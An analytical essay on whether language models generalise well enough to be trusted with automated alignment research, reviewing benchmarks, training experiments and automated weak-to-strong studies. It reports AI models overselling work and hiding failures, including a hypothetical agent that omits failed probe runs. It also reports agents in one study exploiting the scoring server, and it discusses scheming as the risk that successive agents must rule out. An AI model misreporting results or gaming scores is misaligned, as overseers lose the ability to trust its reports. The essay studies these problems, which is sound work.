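# Whether current language models generalise well enough to be trusted with AI safety research

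## What would a model have to generalise to in order to do safety research?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. One branch, alignment research, studies how to build AI systems that do what their developers and users intend, and how to check that they do. Human researchers have led this work so far, but since 2022 people at leading AI companies have planned to hand more and more of it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models on vast amounts of text and then on tasks whose results they can grade. Researchers call a language model an agent when it has tools, such as a computer and the web, and works through many steps by itself.

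Training covers only part of what a safety researcher does. For the rest, a model's abilities and habits have to carry over to work unlike its training tasks, and the people who rely on the model need a way to tell whether that has happened.

### The plan to automate alignment research

In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), OpenAI set a goal of building an AI system aligned well enough to help solve the remaining alignment problems. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike announced that they would lead a team to pursue this goal, with four years and 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured to date. The team would first try to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". Sutskever and Leike reasoned that existing training methods depend on people judging what a model does, and that people will not be able to judge systems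 much smarter than themselves. From the start, the team therefore wanted to understand how a model trained under human oversight would generalise to tasks that humans cannot oversee.

The team has since collapsed, as Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026) recounts, and Leike now leads alignment science at Anthropic. He now argues for the plan more confidently. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he argues that nobody today needs to align a superintelligence directly. It would be enough to build a model "as good as us at alignment research" and aligned enough that its makers trust it with that research more than they trust themselves. People could still understand the model's work because it would be in their own field. If humans can solve the larger problem at all, a human-level automated researcher should be able to as well.

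The other attraction of using AI for safety research is speed. Joe Carlsmith points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that human researchers are slow and scarce, and that if AI takes over capabilities research while safety research still depends on people, they will probably run out of time.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the plan one generation of agents at a time. Agent 0 and its human colleagues study how to align Agent 1. They pool their findings into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability, given all the evidence, that Agent 1 is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys Agent 1, which joins the workforce that vets Agent 2, and so on. Agent 0 has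 to be free of scheming, and the hope is that each step up in capability is small enough for the current agent to do the research that the next one requires. The human share of the work shrinks over time, from setting the targets and deciding what the evidence amounts to, to a role more like that of a funding body reading a grant holder's reports.

### In and out of distribution

A model's training distribution is the range of tasks and situations that its training covered. A task unlike those is out of distribution, and generalisation means performing well on cases that differ from the ones in training. For someone who learned to drive in a small town in summer, an unfamiliar street differs little from what she practised on, a motorway in heavy rain differs more, and a snowy mountain road abroad, where people drive on the other side, differs more still. Her clean record at home is weak evidence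 of how well she would drive on that mountain road.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and can serve as a safety monitor. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes on Google's Gemini models struggled with long inputs and many-turn conversations. The paper describes this as not entirely surprising, because language models also find both hard.

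Being out of distribution is a matter of degree, and for models trained on so much text it is often hard to say whether an input is new at all. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) got around this by training a model from scratch on GPT-4-generated stories that should contain no typos, then adding typos to a chosen percentage of the words. Changing the percentage controlled how far the inputs were from the training data, but alignment research has no comparable way to control that distance.

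A result in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) makes the idea of distance exact for one setting, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Write π for the mix of tasks in training and ρ for the mix at test time. Then

error on ρ ≤ (largest value of ρ/π) × error on π

where the ratio is how much more common a task is in the new mix than it was in the old. If some kind of task turns up fifty times as often in the new work as it did in training, the ceiling on the error rises fiftyfold. If a kind of task never occurred in training, the ratio is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing. A ceiling is only a ceiling, of course, and a model may do far better than the worst case. But this is roughly the position of someone who wants assurance about truly novel research: the mathematics does not rule out success, and does not vouch for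 it either.

According to the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), language models hold up fairly well under mild distribution shifts, but their performance can drop abruptly under severe ones, such as a move to highly specialised jargon. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) distinguishes tasks that lie between those seen in training from tasks that are new. Good results on the first kind are weak evidence of how a model will do on the second. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the further risk that a model looks robust only because the benchmark resembles its training data.

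### The tasks of a safety researcher

How far a research task lies from training depends a good deal on how easily it can be scored. Developers train heavily on tasks that can be scored reliably. The same tasks are convenient for benchmarks, so *Benchmarking real work* predicts that benchmarks will overstate what models can do. The post offers some anecdotal evidence for this, since models seem to do worse on work that people grade by hand.

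Bowkis and colleagues, who take the distinction from Leike, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria and a right answer that experts agree on. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and competent people may differ on the answer. Fuzziness alone need not be a problem. Nobody can write down the full rule for whether a photograph contains a bus, but people judge it reliably, so a developer can train a model on their verdicts. The problem is with hard-to-supervise tasks, which are fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light, without good evidence, and a model trained on their approval would have learned to accept it too.

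| Research task | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code for an experiment | Crisp | Tests show whether the code works |
| Running the experiment | Mostly crisp | The steps are standard, with small choices along the way |
| Designing an evaluation | Fuzzy, partly hard to supervise | A test can run perfectly and measure the wrong thing |
| Interpreting results | Fuzzy, often hard to supervise | The results come from stand-ins for the property of interest |
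| Choosing research directions | Hard to supervise | Whole fields have put great effort into unproductive ideas |
| Judging whether a model is safe | Hard to supervise | The evidence is indirect, and its parts share assumptions |

The last two placings come from Bowkis and colleagues. The middle rows are more debatable, and the rows overlap. Automated red teaming, in which an agent looks for bad behaviour in another model, requires more judgement than it appears to from outside. The agent has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to read an ambiguous transcript and what to report.

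Current models have taken on the tasks at the top of this table first. Leike reports that by January 2026 Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code, running standard workflows mostly by itself and doing most of the transcript reading. Claude had also been getting a passing grade on the team's research brainstorming interview since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, which is some evidence of ability on tasks lower in the table. But Leike also says that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, despite working on them for much of the year, and that he does not really know why.

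Leike thinks the plan can still work despite this. Researchers have already found ways to score progress in several areas of alignment, and automated researchers can work on those. A model with poor taste in ideas can try many of them and let others filter the results. He adds that his team spends only a very small fraction of its time on decisions of taste. This last point seems weaker than the others, because a decision to release a model may take only an afternoon, yet everything that follows depends on it.

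### Why the feedback is weaker

Capabilities research, which aims to make models more able, also has fuzzy parts. Nobody can be certain in advance whether an idea for a new training method is good, but someone can train a model with it and check the benchmarks, and a bad idea wastes some money and time. The corresponding signal for alignment would be whether a deployed model takes a seriously harmful action, which nobody can safely test. Researchers instead use proxies: behavioural tests, signs inside the model, and trials of a technique on weaker, safer models. Someone then has to judge what the proxies imply about the model that matters.

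Charlie Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, describes this as a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is. Giving a new drug to a patient is a very direct test but may kill them, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not show what would happen in a body. An AI meant to make money can be tested on a simulated trading account, then a real one, then the value of a whole company. These steps are fairly gradual, and even a reckless firm could take some of them and learn from each. Alignment may have no such gradual steps, because the most direct experiment is to deploy a misaligned superintelligence and observe what happens.

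Carlsmith is more hopeful about much of the field. He distinguishes work that aims to raise a number, work that resembles normal science, and conceptual work, which people can check only by thinking and arguing. He thinks most experimental alignment research resembles normal science, which humans have a good record of evaluating. He also expects companies to fund solutions to the difficulties it shares with biology and software, because they badly want to automate those fields too. He worries mainly about conceptual work, such as identifying threats in advance or weighing a whole case for safety, but he is cautiously optimistic that a first trustworthy automated researcher will not require major conceptual advances.

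The disagreement with Bowkis and colleagues is about why science has a good record. They credit iteration. Physicists were wrong about the aether, for example, and later experiments corrected the error. An alignment team that is wrong about a sufficiently powerful model may not get the chance to run another experiment. How much this matters depends on whether lessons from present models apply to much stronger ones, which Griffin leaves open. If each generation differs only slightly from the last, most mistakes should show up while they still do little harm.

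Weak feedback also limits how developers can train models for safety research. One option is to train on a proxy, a task that is easier to grade, and hope that the skill carries over. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. A model could become excellent at the prediction but also learn the tests' blind spots. To check whether the skill had carried over, someone would have to grade the true task, which is the difficulty the proxy was meant to avoid. Bowkis and colleagues take little comfort from how well models now write, because people can recognise good writing even though it is hard to define, so the training signal was sound.

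### Competence, honesty and methods

The discussion so far has mostly been about competence, the ability to do the work. Two other things also have to generalise, and competence doesn't guarantee either of them.

One requirement is honesty and diligence. A model has to report accurately what it did and found, and keep checking its work even when the checks are tedious and nobody will repeat them. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, writes that current systems oversell their work, leave out problems and claim to have finished when they clearly have not. He sees this mostly on tasks that are large, difficult or hard for a program to check. This is one experienced user's judgement, but if he is right, the lapses fall mostly in the lower half of the table.

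The methods that a model discovers must also generalise. A detector or training technique is useful for safety only if it works on models and data other than those it was developed on. Even an honest and able researcher can produce a method that fails to generalise in this way.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to build a probe that detects lies. The agent writes sound code, tests the probe on one model with short questions, gets 95% accuracy and reports exactly that. The developer then uses the probe on a newer model that holds long conversations, and it does little better than chance. The agent was competent at the assigned task and honest about the results, but its method did not generalise to the new setting. Now suppose the agent also tries long conversations, sees the probe fail and leaves those runs out of its report. It is as competent as before, or slightly more so, because it thought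 of the right test, but its dishonesty leaves the developer with the same useless probe and no warning.

The two failures need different remedies. Testing on new models and data would expose a method that does not generalise, whoever invented it. Such testing would do much less to show whether an agent's account of its own work is complete.

### Why a good average is not enough

Being right most of the time is enough for many uses of a language model, but not for some decisions in safety research. If nine of ten suggested experiments are sensible, a researcher can discard the tenth. Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* describes a problem where errors can't be discarded this way, which it calls "generalization without room for mistakes": an AI has to reject catastrophically dangerous options when it really has them, and nobody can safely test for that directly. Judging whether a new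 model is safe to deploy is somewhat similar, because a thousand good analyses do little to make up for one that wrongly clears a dangerous model.

The generation-by-generation plan makes the requirement stricter, since each assessment rests on the one before. If each assessment independently had a 95% chance of being right, ten in a row would all be right only about 60% of the time. Real errors would not be independent, because a later generation might catch an earlier mistake or might inherit the blind spot that caused it, in which case errors could go unnoticed. Greenblatt and Stastny (2026), in *How do we more safely defer to AIs*, therefore ask for more than the absence of scheming before people hand over the work. They say the AIs would also have to be effective at aligning their successors and reason well where feedback is poor or missing. Greenblatt and Stastny also want both competence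 and wisdom to improve with each generation, probably by more than ordinary capabilities work would achieve.

When people cannot check a piece of work, they rely on what they know about whoever produced it. Carlsmith notes that a researcher often has good evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to get the right answer, and that such evidence is harder to get for an AI. He therefore treats trust in an AI as a question of generalisation. The evidence has to come from tasks where people can check the answers and support predictions about tasks where they cannot.

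## How well do models' skills carry over to problems unlike their training?

A model may solve a new problem in at least three ways. It may recall something similar and adapt the old solution, apply a general skill such as planning or deduction, or search by trying a great many approaches and keeping one that passes a check. Anyone who wants to predict how well a model will do at safety research needs to know which of these it relies on, because recall helps only where the new research resembles published work, and search requires a way to tell good results from bad ones.

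The explanations can also be combined. Marcus's *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* quotes the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who attributes AI's surprising results in mathematics to enormous patience and familiarity with a vast range of techniques. On this view, a model searches through methods it recalls.

Researchers can separate the explanations, at least roughly, by changing the problem or the conditions:

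| Test | Prediction if the model relies on recall | Prediction if it has a general skill | Prediction if it searches against a checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alter a well-known problem | Score falls | Score holds | Score holds |
| Pose a problem written after training ended | Score falls, unless older problems resemble it | Score holds | Score holds |
| Take away the checker | Score holds | Score holds | Score falls |

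These predictions assume that the new problems are no harder than the old ones, which is difficult to guarantee. Removing a checker completely is also difficult, because developers can use it to train the model, the model can use it while working, and someone can use it afterwards to decide which results to publish.

### Altered problems

In 2024 and 2025 sceptics had fairly good evidence that models relied on recall. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple changed the names and numbers in questions from a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Most of the models they tested did worse on the new versions. They then added a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer, such as a remark that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. Scores fell by up to 65%, though the score of o1-preview, an early OpenAI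 model that reasons at length before answering, fell by only about 17%.

This shows that the models of the time were brittle, but it is weaker evidence that they could not reason at all. School problems rarely contain irrelevant numbers, so a pupil might also try to use every number given. The study did not test people on the altered questions for comparison.

A second Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee and colleagues, 2025), tested models on puzzles whose difficulty the researchers could set exactly. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Reasoning models solved the small stacks, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Near that size they also began to write less reasoning, even though their output limit allowed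 more.

Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that much of the collapse came from how the models were tested. The Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks takes 32,767 moves, more than the models could write out in full, and some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet models scored zero for not solving them. In a few informal trials, he asked models for a short program that would print the moves, and they produced one. His reply seems to explain the failures on the largest puzzles better than those on the medium-sized ones, where the models had room to write out every move.

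Both papers describe models that are now well out of date. Later models have done very well at long games with unfamiliar rules, which strongly suggests that they can carry out plans with many steps.

### ARC-AGI-3

The games come from *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a benchmark built to test how quickly a player learns something new. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to experiment to work out what the objects do and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine lessons from the earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, could solve all the games.

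The design limits recall by requiring each game to differ from existing video games and from the other games in the set. As a practical test, the designers treated two games as probably too alike if one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. The design limits search by scoring players on how many actions they take compared with a human baseline, so blind trial and error lowers the score. The designers also checked that random play over a million steps did not beat any level after the tutorial.

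In March 2026 the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship, scored 62.7% on the benchmark's unpublished games. Both models were tested with the Standard harness. A harness is the software that shows a model each new situation, passes on its actions and controls what it can remember. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes that the model writes.

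Astra also scored 99.9% on the same games with a different harness, Provider Adapter, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the conversation when it grows long. Press coverage often compared that score with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out.

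| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Astra did far better on the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than on the Standard harness at full effort. OpenAI had already seen the same pattern with Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded Sol's reasoning, so Sol had to work out each game afresh after every move. Sol also gradually lost access to its earliest moves. Retaining its reasoning and condensing its history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

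The Next Web's headline therefore overstates the result slightly. The adapter lets the model keep its earlier reasoning, but it contains no solver and no knowledge of the games, so the model still has to solve them itself. The 99.9% score is good evidence of what Astra can learn when it has access to that reasoning, while the 62.7% score partly measures how well it takes notes. The gap also shows that a test result applies to a model together with its software. If a company tests a research agent in one harness and uses it in another, the result may not carry over, because a change of this kind moved Astra's score by 37 points.

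Searching by trying moves in the game explains little of this result. On the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It could still have searched while thinking, which the score does not count. In another setup, which let it run code, Astra wrote a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and used another program to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. It had in effect built its own checker, which it could do because the game responded to every move.

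Recall is harder to rule out. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper explains that a developer can defeat this kind of test without any model seeing the hidden tasks, by generating huge numbers of similar tasks, having a model solve them and training on the verified solutions. ARC Prize believes this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 on them, the model matched numbers to the correct colours in its reasoning, although the prompt did not give the colour code. Developers had several months and 25 public games to prepare for ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's account of Astra's result does not examine whether OpenAI trained on anything similar.

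Astra may have learned the games entirely on the spot, but they have fixed rules and a definite end. ARC Prize makes this point too, and does not claim that the result shows general intelligence. A safety researcher often has to decide what would count as success, and gets no automatic confirmation when she is right.

### Research-level mathematics

Mathematics offers problems that are much closer to research, and progress there has been just as fast. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard problems with definite answers, kept mostly private by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro, a 2025 model, solved six of 48 problems (13%). It also solved six in a second run, but not all the same ones, so a good part of its success on any one problem was luck. OpenAI claims 98% for Astra. The two figures are not quite comparable,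 because in June 2026 Epoch AI found errors in many FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions, which makes it hard to rule out recall.

No model can have memorised the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 such problems from the work of mathematician Paul Erdős. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 652 open problems, from which Bloom chose the 68 that seemed most interesting and difficult. The model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt, $300 of computing and 72 hours, with no internet access.

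Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. Four other leading models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets, and it solved three more. Astra solved two of the five on every attempt and the other three on only some, so repeated attempts helped a little. The total cost rose from about $20,000 to over $220,000, and Astra solved none of the other 63 problems. Each solution cost between $47 and $1,384. The successful attempts cost less than $6,000 in total, so about 97% of the money went on attempts that failed.

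This result came from searching through many attempts, with Lean to check them. Because Lean identified the failures automatically, they cost Epoch AI only money. If each attempt had instead produced a plausible essay on how to align a model, someone would have had to work out which few to believe.

The 3% probably underestimates the model's mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can take more work than finding it. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, and a later translation into Lean took 1.2 million lines of code. Others have also done better on the same list. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, with or without AI, and credited many of them to a large release of proofs by OpenAI that month.

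First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, is the closest thing to a test with no checker. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) collected ten problems that their contributors had solved but never published. Four AI systems had 24 hours to write proofs in ordinary mathematical language without human help, and experts refereed the proofs without knowing which system had written them. *Nature* described it as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

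*AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that at least one system earned a passing grade on seven of the ten maths problems, and that the best single system got six or seven basically right. This is strong evidence that models can succeed without a program checking their work as they go. The organisers had thrown out problems that follow quickly from a published result, and several leading models had failed on all ten in a half-hour trial the month before. On one problem about random processes, a system's correct proof took a different route from the human one and impressed the referees.

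The referees also noted that the systems tended to do best on problems that resembled published ones. Three of the four solved a problem in discrete geometry by translating the proof of an earlier, analogous result, and several solutions reused the earlier paper's wording and even its labels without citing it. No system made real progress on a problem in metric geometry. Proofs often covered the routine parts in great detail but skimmed over the hardest step, with only a remark that it followed from standard arguments or a citation to a paper that did not contain the claimed result.

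That last habit matters more for safety research than the pass rate does. A reader who spot-checks the easy parts of such a proof will find them correct. Only someone who already knows which parts are hard will check the right place, and in a field as young as AI safety there may be no such person.

Human selection can also make a system look more reliable than it is. Entrants ran their own tests for the project's first batch, and OpenAI says that people picked some of its answers as the best of a few attempts. Even so, Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that one answer the company had been confident in turned out to be wrong.

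### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts on 372 groups of results, written largely by an unreleased model. If most of them are right, they are the most impressive evidence so far that a model can solve problems beyond its training, but most are still unverified. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results come with a Lean proof. Readers have to check the rest themselves, and some experts have found the papers close to unreadable. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician writes that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it.

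OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. A mistaken sign had invalidated the argument of one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Three withdrawals out of 722 would be a very low error rate if experts had checked every manuscript, but nobody has had time to do that.

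The release doesn't give a success rate either. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems the model could not solve. Without them, outsiders cannot tell which kinds of problem the model fails on, which is what someone studying generalisation would most like to know.

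### Why mathematics is a favourable case

A proof in Lean either passes or fails, and checking it takes little effort. Developers can therefore reward a model for correct proofs during training with little risk of rewarding a persuasive mistake. At test time, the model can try again after each failure, and once it succeeds, people can use the proof without having to trust the model.

Some of the most notable results do not seem to depend on Lean during the search. OpenAI says its model took about 88 hours to produce its claimed solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and then 17 hours to formalise and verify it. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes the same order for a set of results from Astra, with the argument first, then a manuscript that people prepared with the model, and the Lean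 version last. So the model can probably tell good arguments from bad ones to some extent without Lean, at least in mathematics, where it has had plenty of practice with exact feedback.

Lean confirms only that a formal statement follows from the rules, so people still have to check that it is the statement they care about. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks that the Lean code does contain a valid solution, but a mathematician reading the paper could not rely on it to confirm the paper's argument.

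In alignment, where a test can run perfectly and still measure the wrong thing, this last problem is most of the difficulty.

### Does training on checkable tasks help with the others?

Training on a checkable proxy task is useful for safety research only if the skill carries over to work without exact feedback. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* casts doubt on this. It states that reasoning models can automate work in a field when the underlying model already knows a lot about it and the field supplies exact feedback on correctness, but show limited ability elsewhere.

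A controlled experiment can test this by training copies of one model on different tasks and comparing them across all the tasks. How well skills carry over depends partly on the training method. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan and colleagues examined more than 20 models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that did well at mathematics had failed to carry the gains over to other fields. They then trained one model on mathematics alone in two ways. Training it to imitate worked solutions often weakened its general abilities, while the gains carried over much better with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is rewarded for good attempts.

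Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward*, separated the effect of the training tasks from that of the reward. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on sets of 5,000 prompts. Each set contained competition mathematics, questions from the web with known answers (mostly in science and engineering), or open-ended conversation. The reward came either from a verifier, which compares the final answer with the correct one, or from a reward model, which has learned from human preferences to predict which responses people will like. They tested the trained models on mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and open-ended prompts (AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which measure how often a judge prefers the model's responses to those of a fixed rival).

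| Training | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web questions, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

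Training a model on mathematics problems, with a verifier checking its answers, raised its programming score by 24 points, although the prompts contained almost no programming. The model seems to have learned a general skill, or at least one that mathematics and programming share. The same training also raised its scores for open-ended conversation, by 26 points on AlpacaEval and 38 on Arena-Hard. Some of these gains may have come only from the base model learning to give a usable answer.

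The gains in conversation then levelled off well below what direct training achieved, and training on more problems with checkable answers did not close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, which its developers had trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts, scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval and 65.0 on Arena-Hard, about the same as the small mathematics run. By contrast, training on conversation, which has no answer key, raised MATH500 scores nearly as much as training on mathematics did.

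Some results were null or negative. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model trained on mathematics with a verifier stayed at 43.4, and the one trained on web questions with a verifier fell to 38.9. A version trained to imitate worked mathematics solutions fell to 10.1 and also got worse at mathematics. When Yin and colleagues trained on mathematics and conversation together, scoring the mathematics half with a verifier instead of the reward model raised the MATH500 score by 2.4 points but lowered the AlpacaEval score by 7.5.

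Practice on checkable tasks improves a model at some uncheckable ones, but less than practice on the uncheckable tasks themselves. This would fit the slow progress Leike saw at Anthropic on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, though the comparison is loose because his team's models are far larger than the ones in this experiment.

The result offers limited reassurance for safety research, because conversation is an easy kind of fuzzy task that people judge fairly well. The judge in these tests was another language model, so the scores measure its preferences, and the responses it preferred were not necessarily sound. Yin and colleagues did not test any hard-to-supervise tasks, where a reward model would also learn people's errors.

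Another approach is to make open-ended tasks checkable. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) proposes recasting open-ended training examples as multiple-choice questions, so that a program can mark the model's choice. The paper also notes that researchers have done little work on open-ended tasks that have many acceptable answers and no clear criteria. The method could well help a model learn to pick the better of two summaries. But to use it for safety arguments, someone would first have to know which of two arguments is better.

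## Can models find working alignment methods when a score tells them how they are doing?

Some alignment problems already come with a score and don't need to be recast as multiple-choice questions. For example, a developer who wants a model to lie less can test it for lying before and after changing its training. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme gave several such problems to automated alignment researchers (AARs), agents that propose, run and analyse alignment experiments by themselves. The AARs raised the scores a great deal and beat the human baselines. It is less clear whether their methods would also work on other data and models, and the answer varies by method.

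### Weak-to-strong supervision

To study how people might supervise models that know more than they do, researchers have a small, weak model stand in for the human supervisor. This teacher labels training examples, making many mistakes, and the researchers train a stronger model, the student, on those labels. The student may copy the teacher's mistakes, or it may end up better than the teacher if it already knows most of what it needs and uses the labels mainly to work out what the task is.

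The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

where the ceiling is what the student would score after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the ceiling is 80%. A PGR of 0 leaves the student at 60%, and a PGR of 1 takes it to 80%. A PGR of 0.23 means the student scores 64.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 means it scores 79.4%.

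In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, both small open models, and the main task was to predict which of two chat responses people prefer. Each agent had its own workspace, shared a forum and code store with the others, and could submit predictions to a server that returned their PGR. The researchers kept the correct labels out of the workspaces. They gave each agent a vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data, and otherwise left it alone.

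Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents then reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

However, the two humans tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had several times as many hours. The result is strong evidence that a large search guided by a score can beat a week of careful tuning, but weaker evidence that the agents are better researchers than the humans.

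Many of the agents' methods are easy enough to follow. One of them, Overlap Density, had a PGR of 0.75. It checks whether training examples with similar internal representations in the student have the same label from the teacher. A label that differs from those of similar examples is more likely to be wrong, so the method trains the student only on the half of the examples whose labels fit best. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have spent proposing them. If that continues, people could supervise much more research than they could do themselves, though Wen and colleagues expect that harder-to-verify ideas will eventually appear.

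The starting directions mattered a good deal. Without them, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas, and their best PGR was a little under three times the human baseline, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). A fixed workflow also made the agents perform worse, because it pushed them into full-scale experiments before they had tested the underlying assumption on a small scale. Anthropic suggests, much as Leike does, that generating many ideas might make up for poor research taste. This seems right when a program can score each idea, as it did here.

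### Transfer to other data and models

The 0.97 comes from test data whose answers the agents could not see, but they could ask for a score as often as they liked. They could therefore improve their results on that particular test by trial and error. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set had essentially become a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. Some agents also exploited the scoring outright, and the researchers disqualified those entries.

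The cleaner evidence comes from two further tasks, judging whether solutions to mathematics problems are correct and whether programs work correctly. Wen and colleagues applied two methods that the agents had developed on the chat data to these tasks, adjusting only the methods' settings. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still about double the human baseline. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. That method relied heavily on the student's ability before training, and the untrained student was much weaker at judging code.

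Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the winning method failed in production, and Anthropic's summary also calls the tested method the most effective one. The technical account identifies it as a different method, with a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data, and describes no production trial of the winning method, which scored 0.97.

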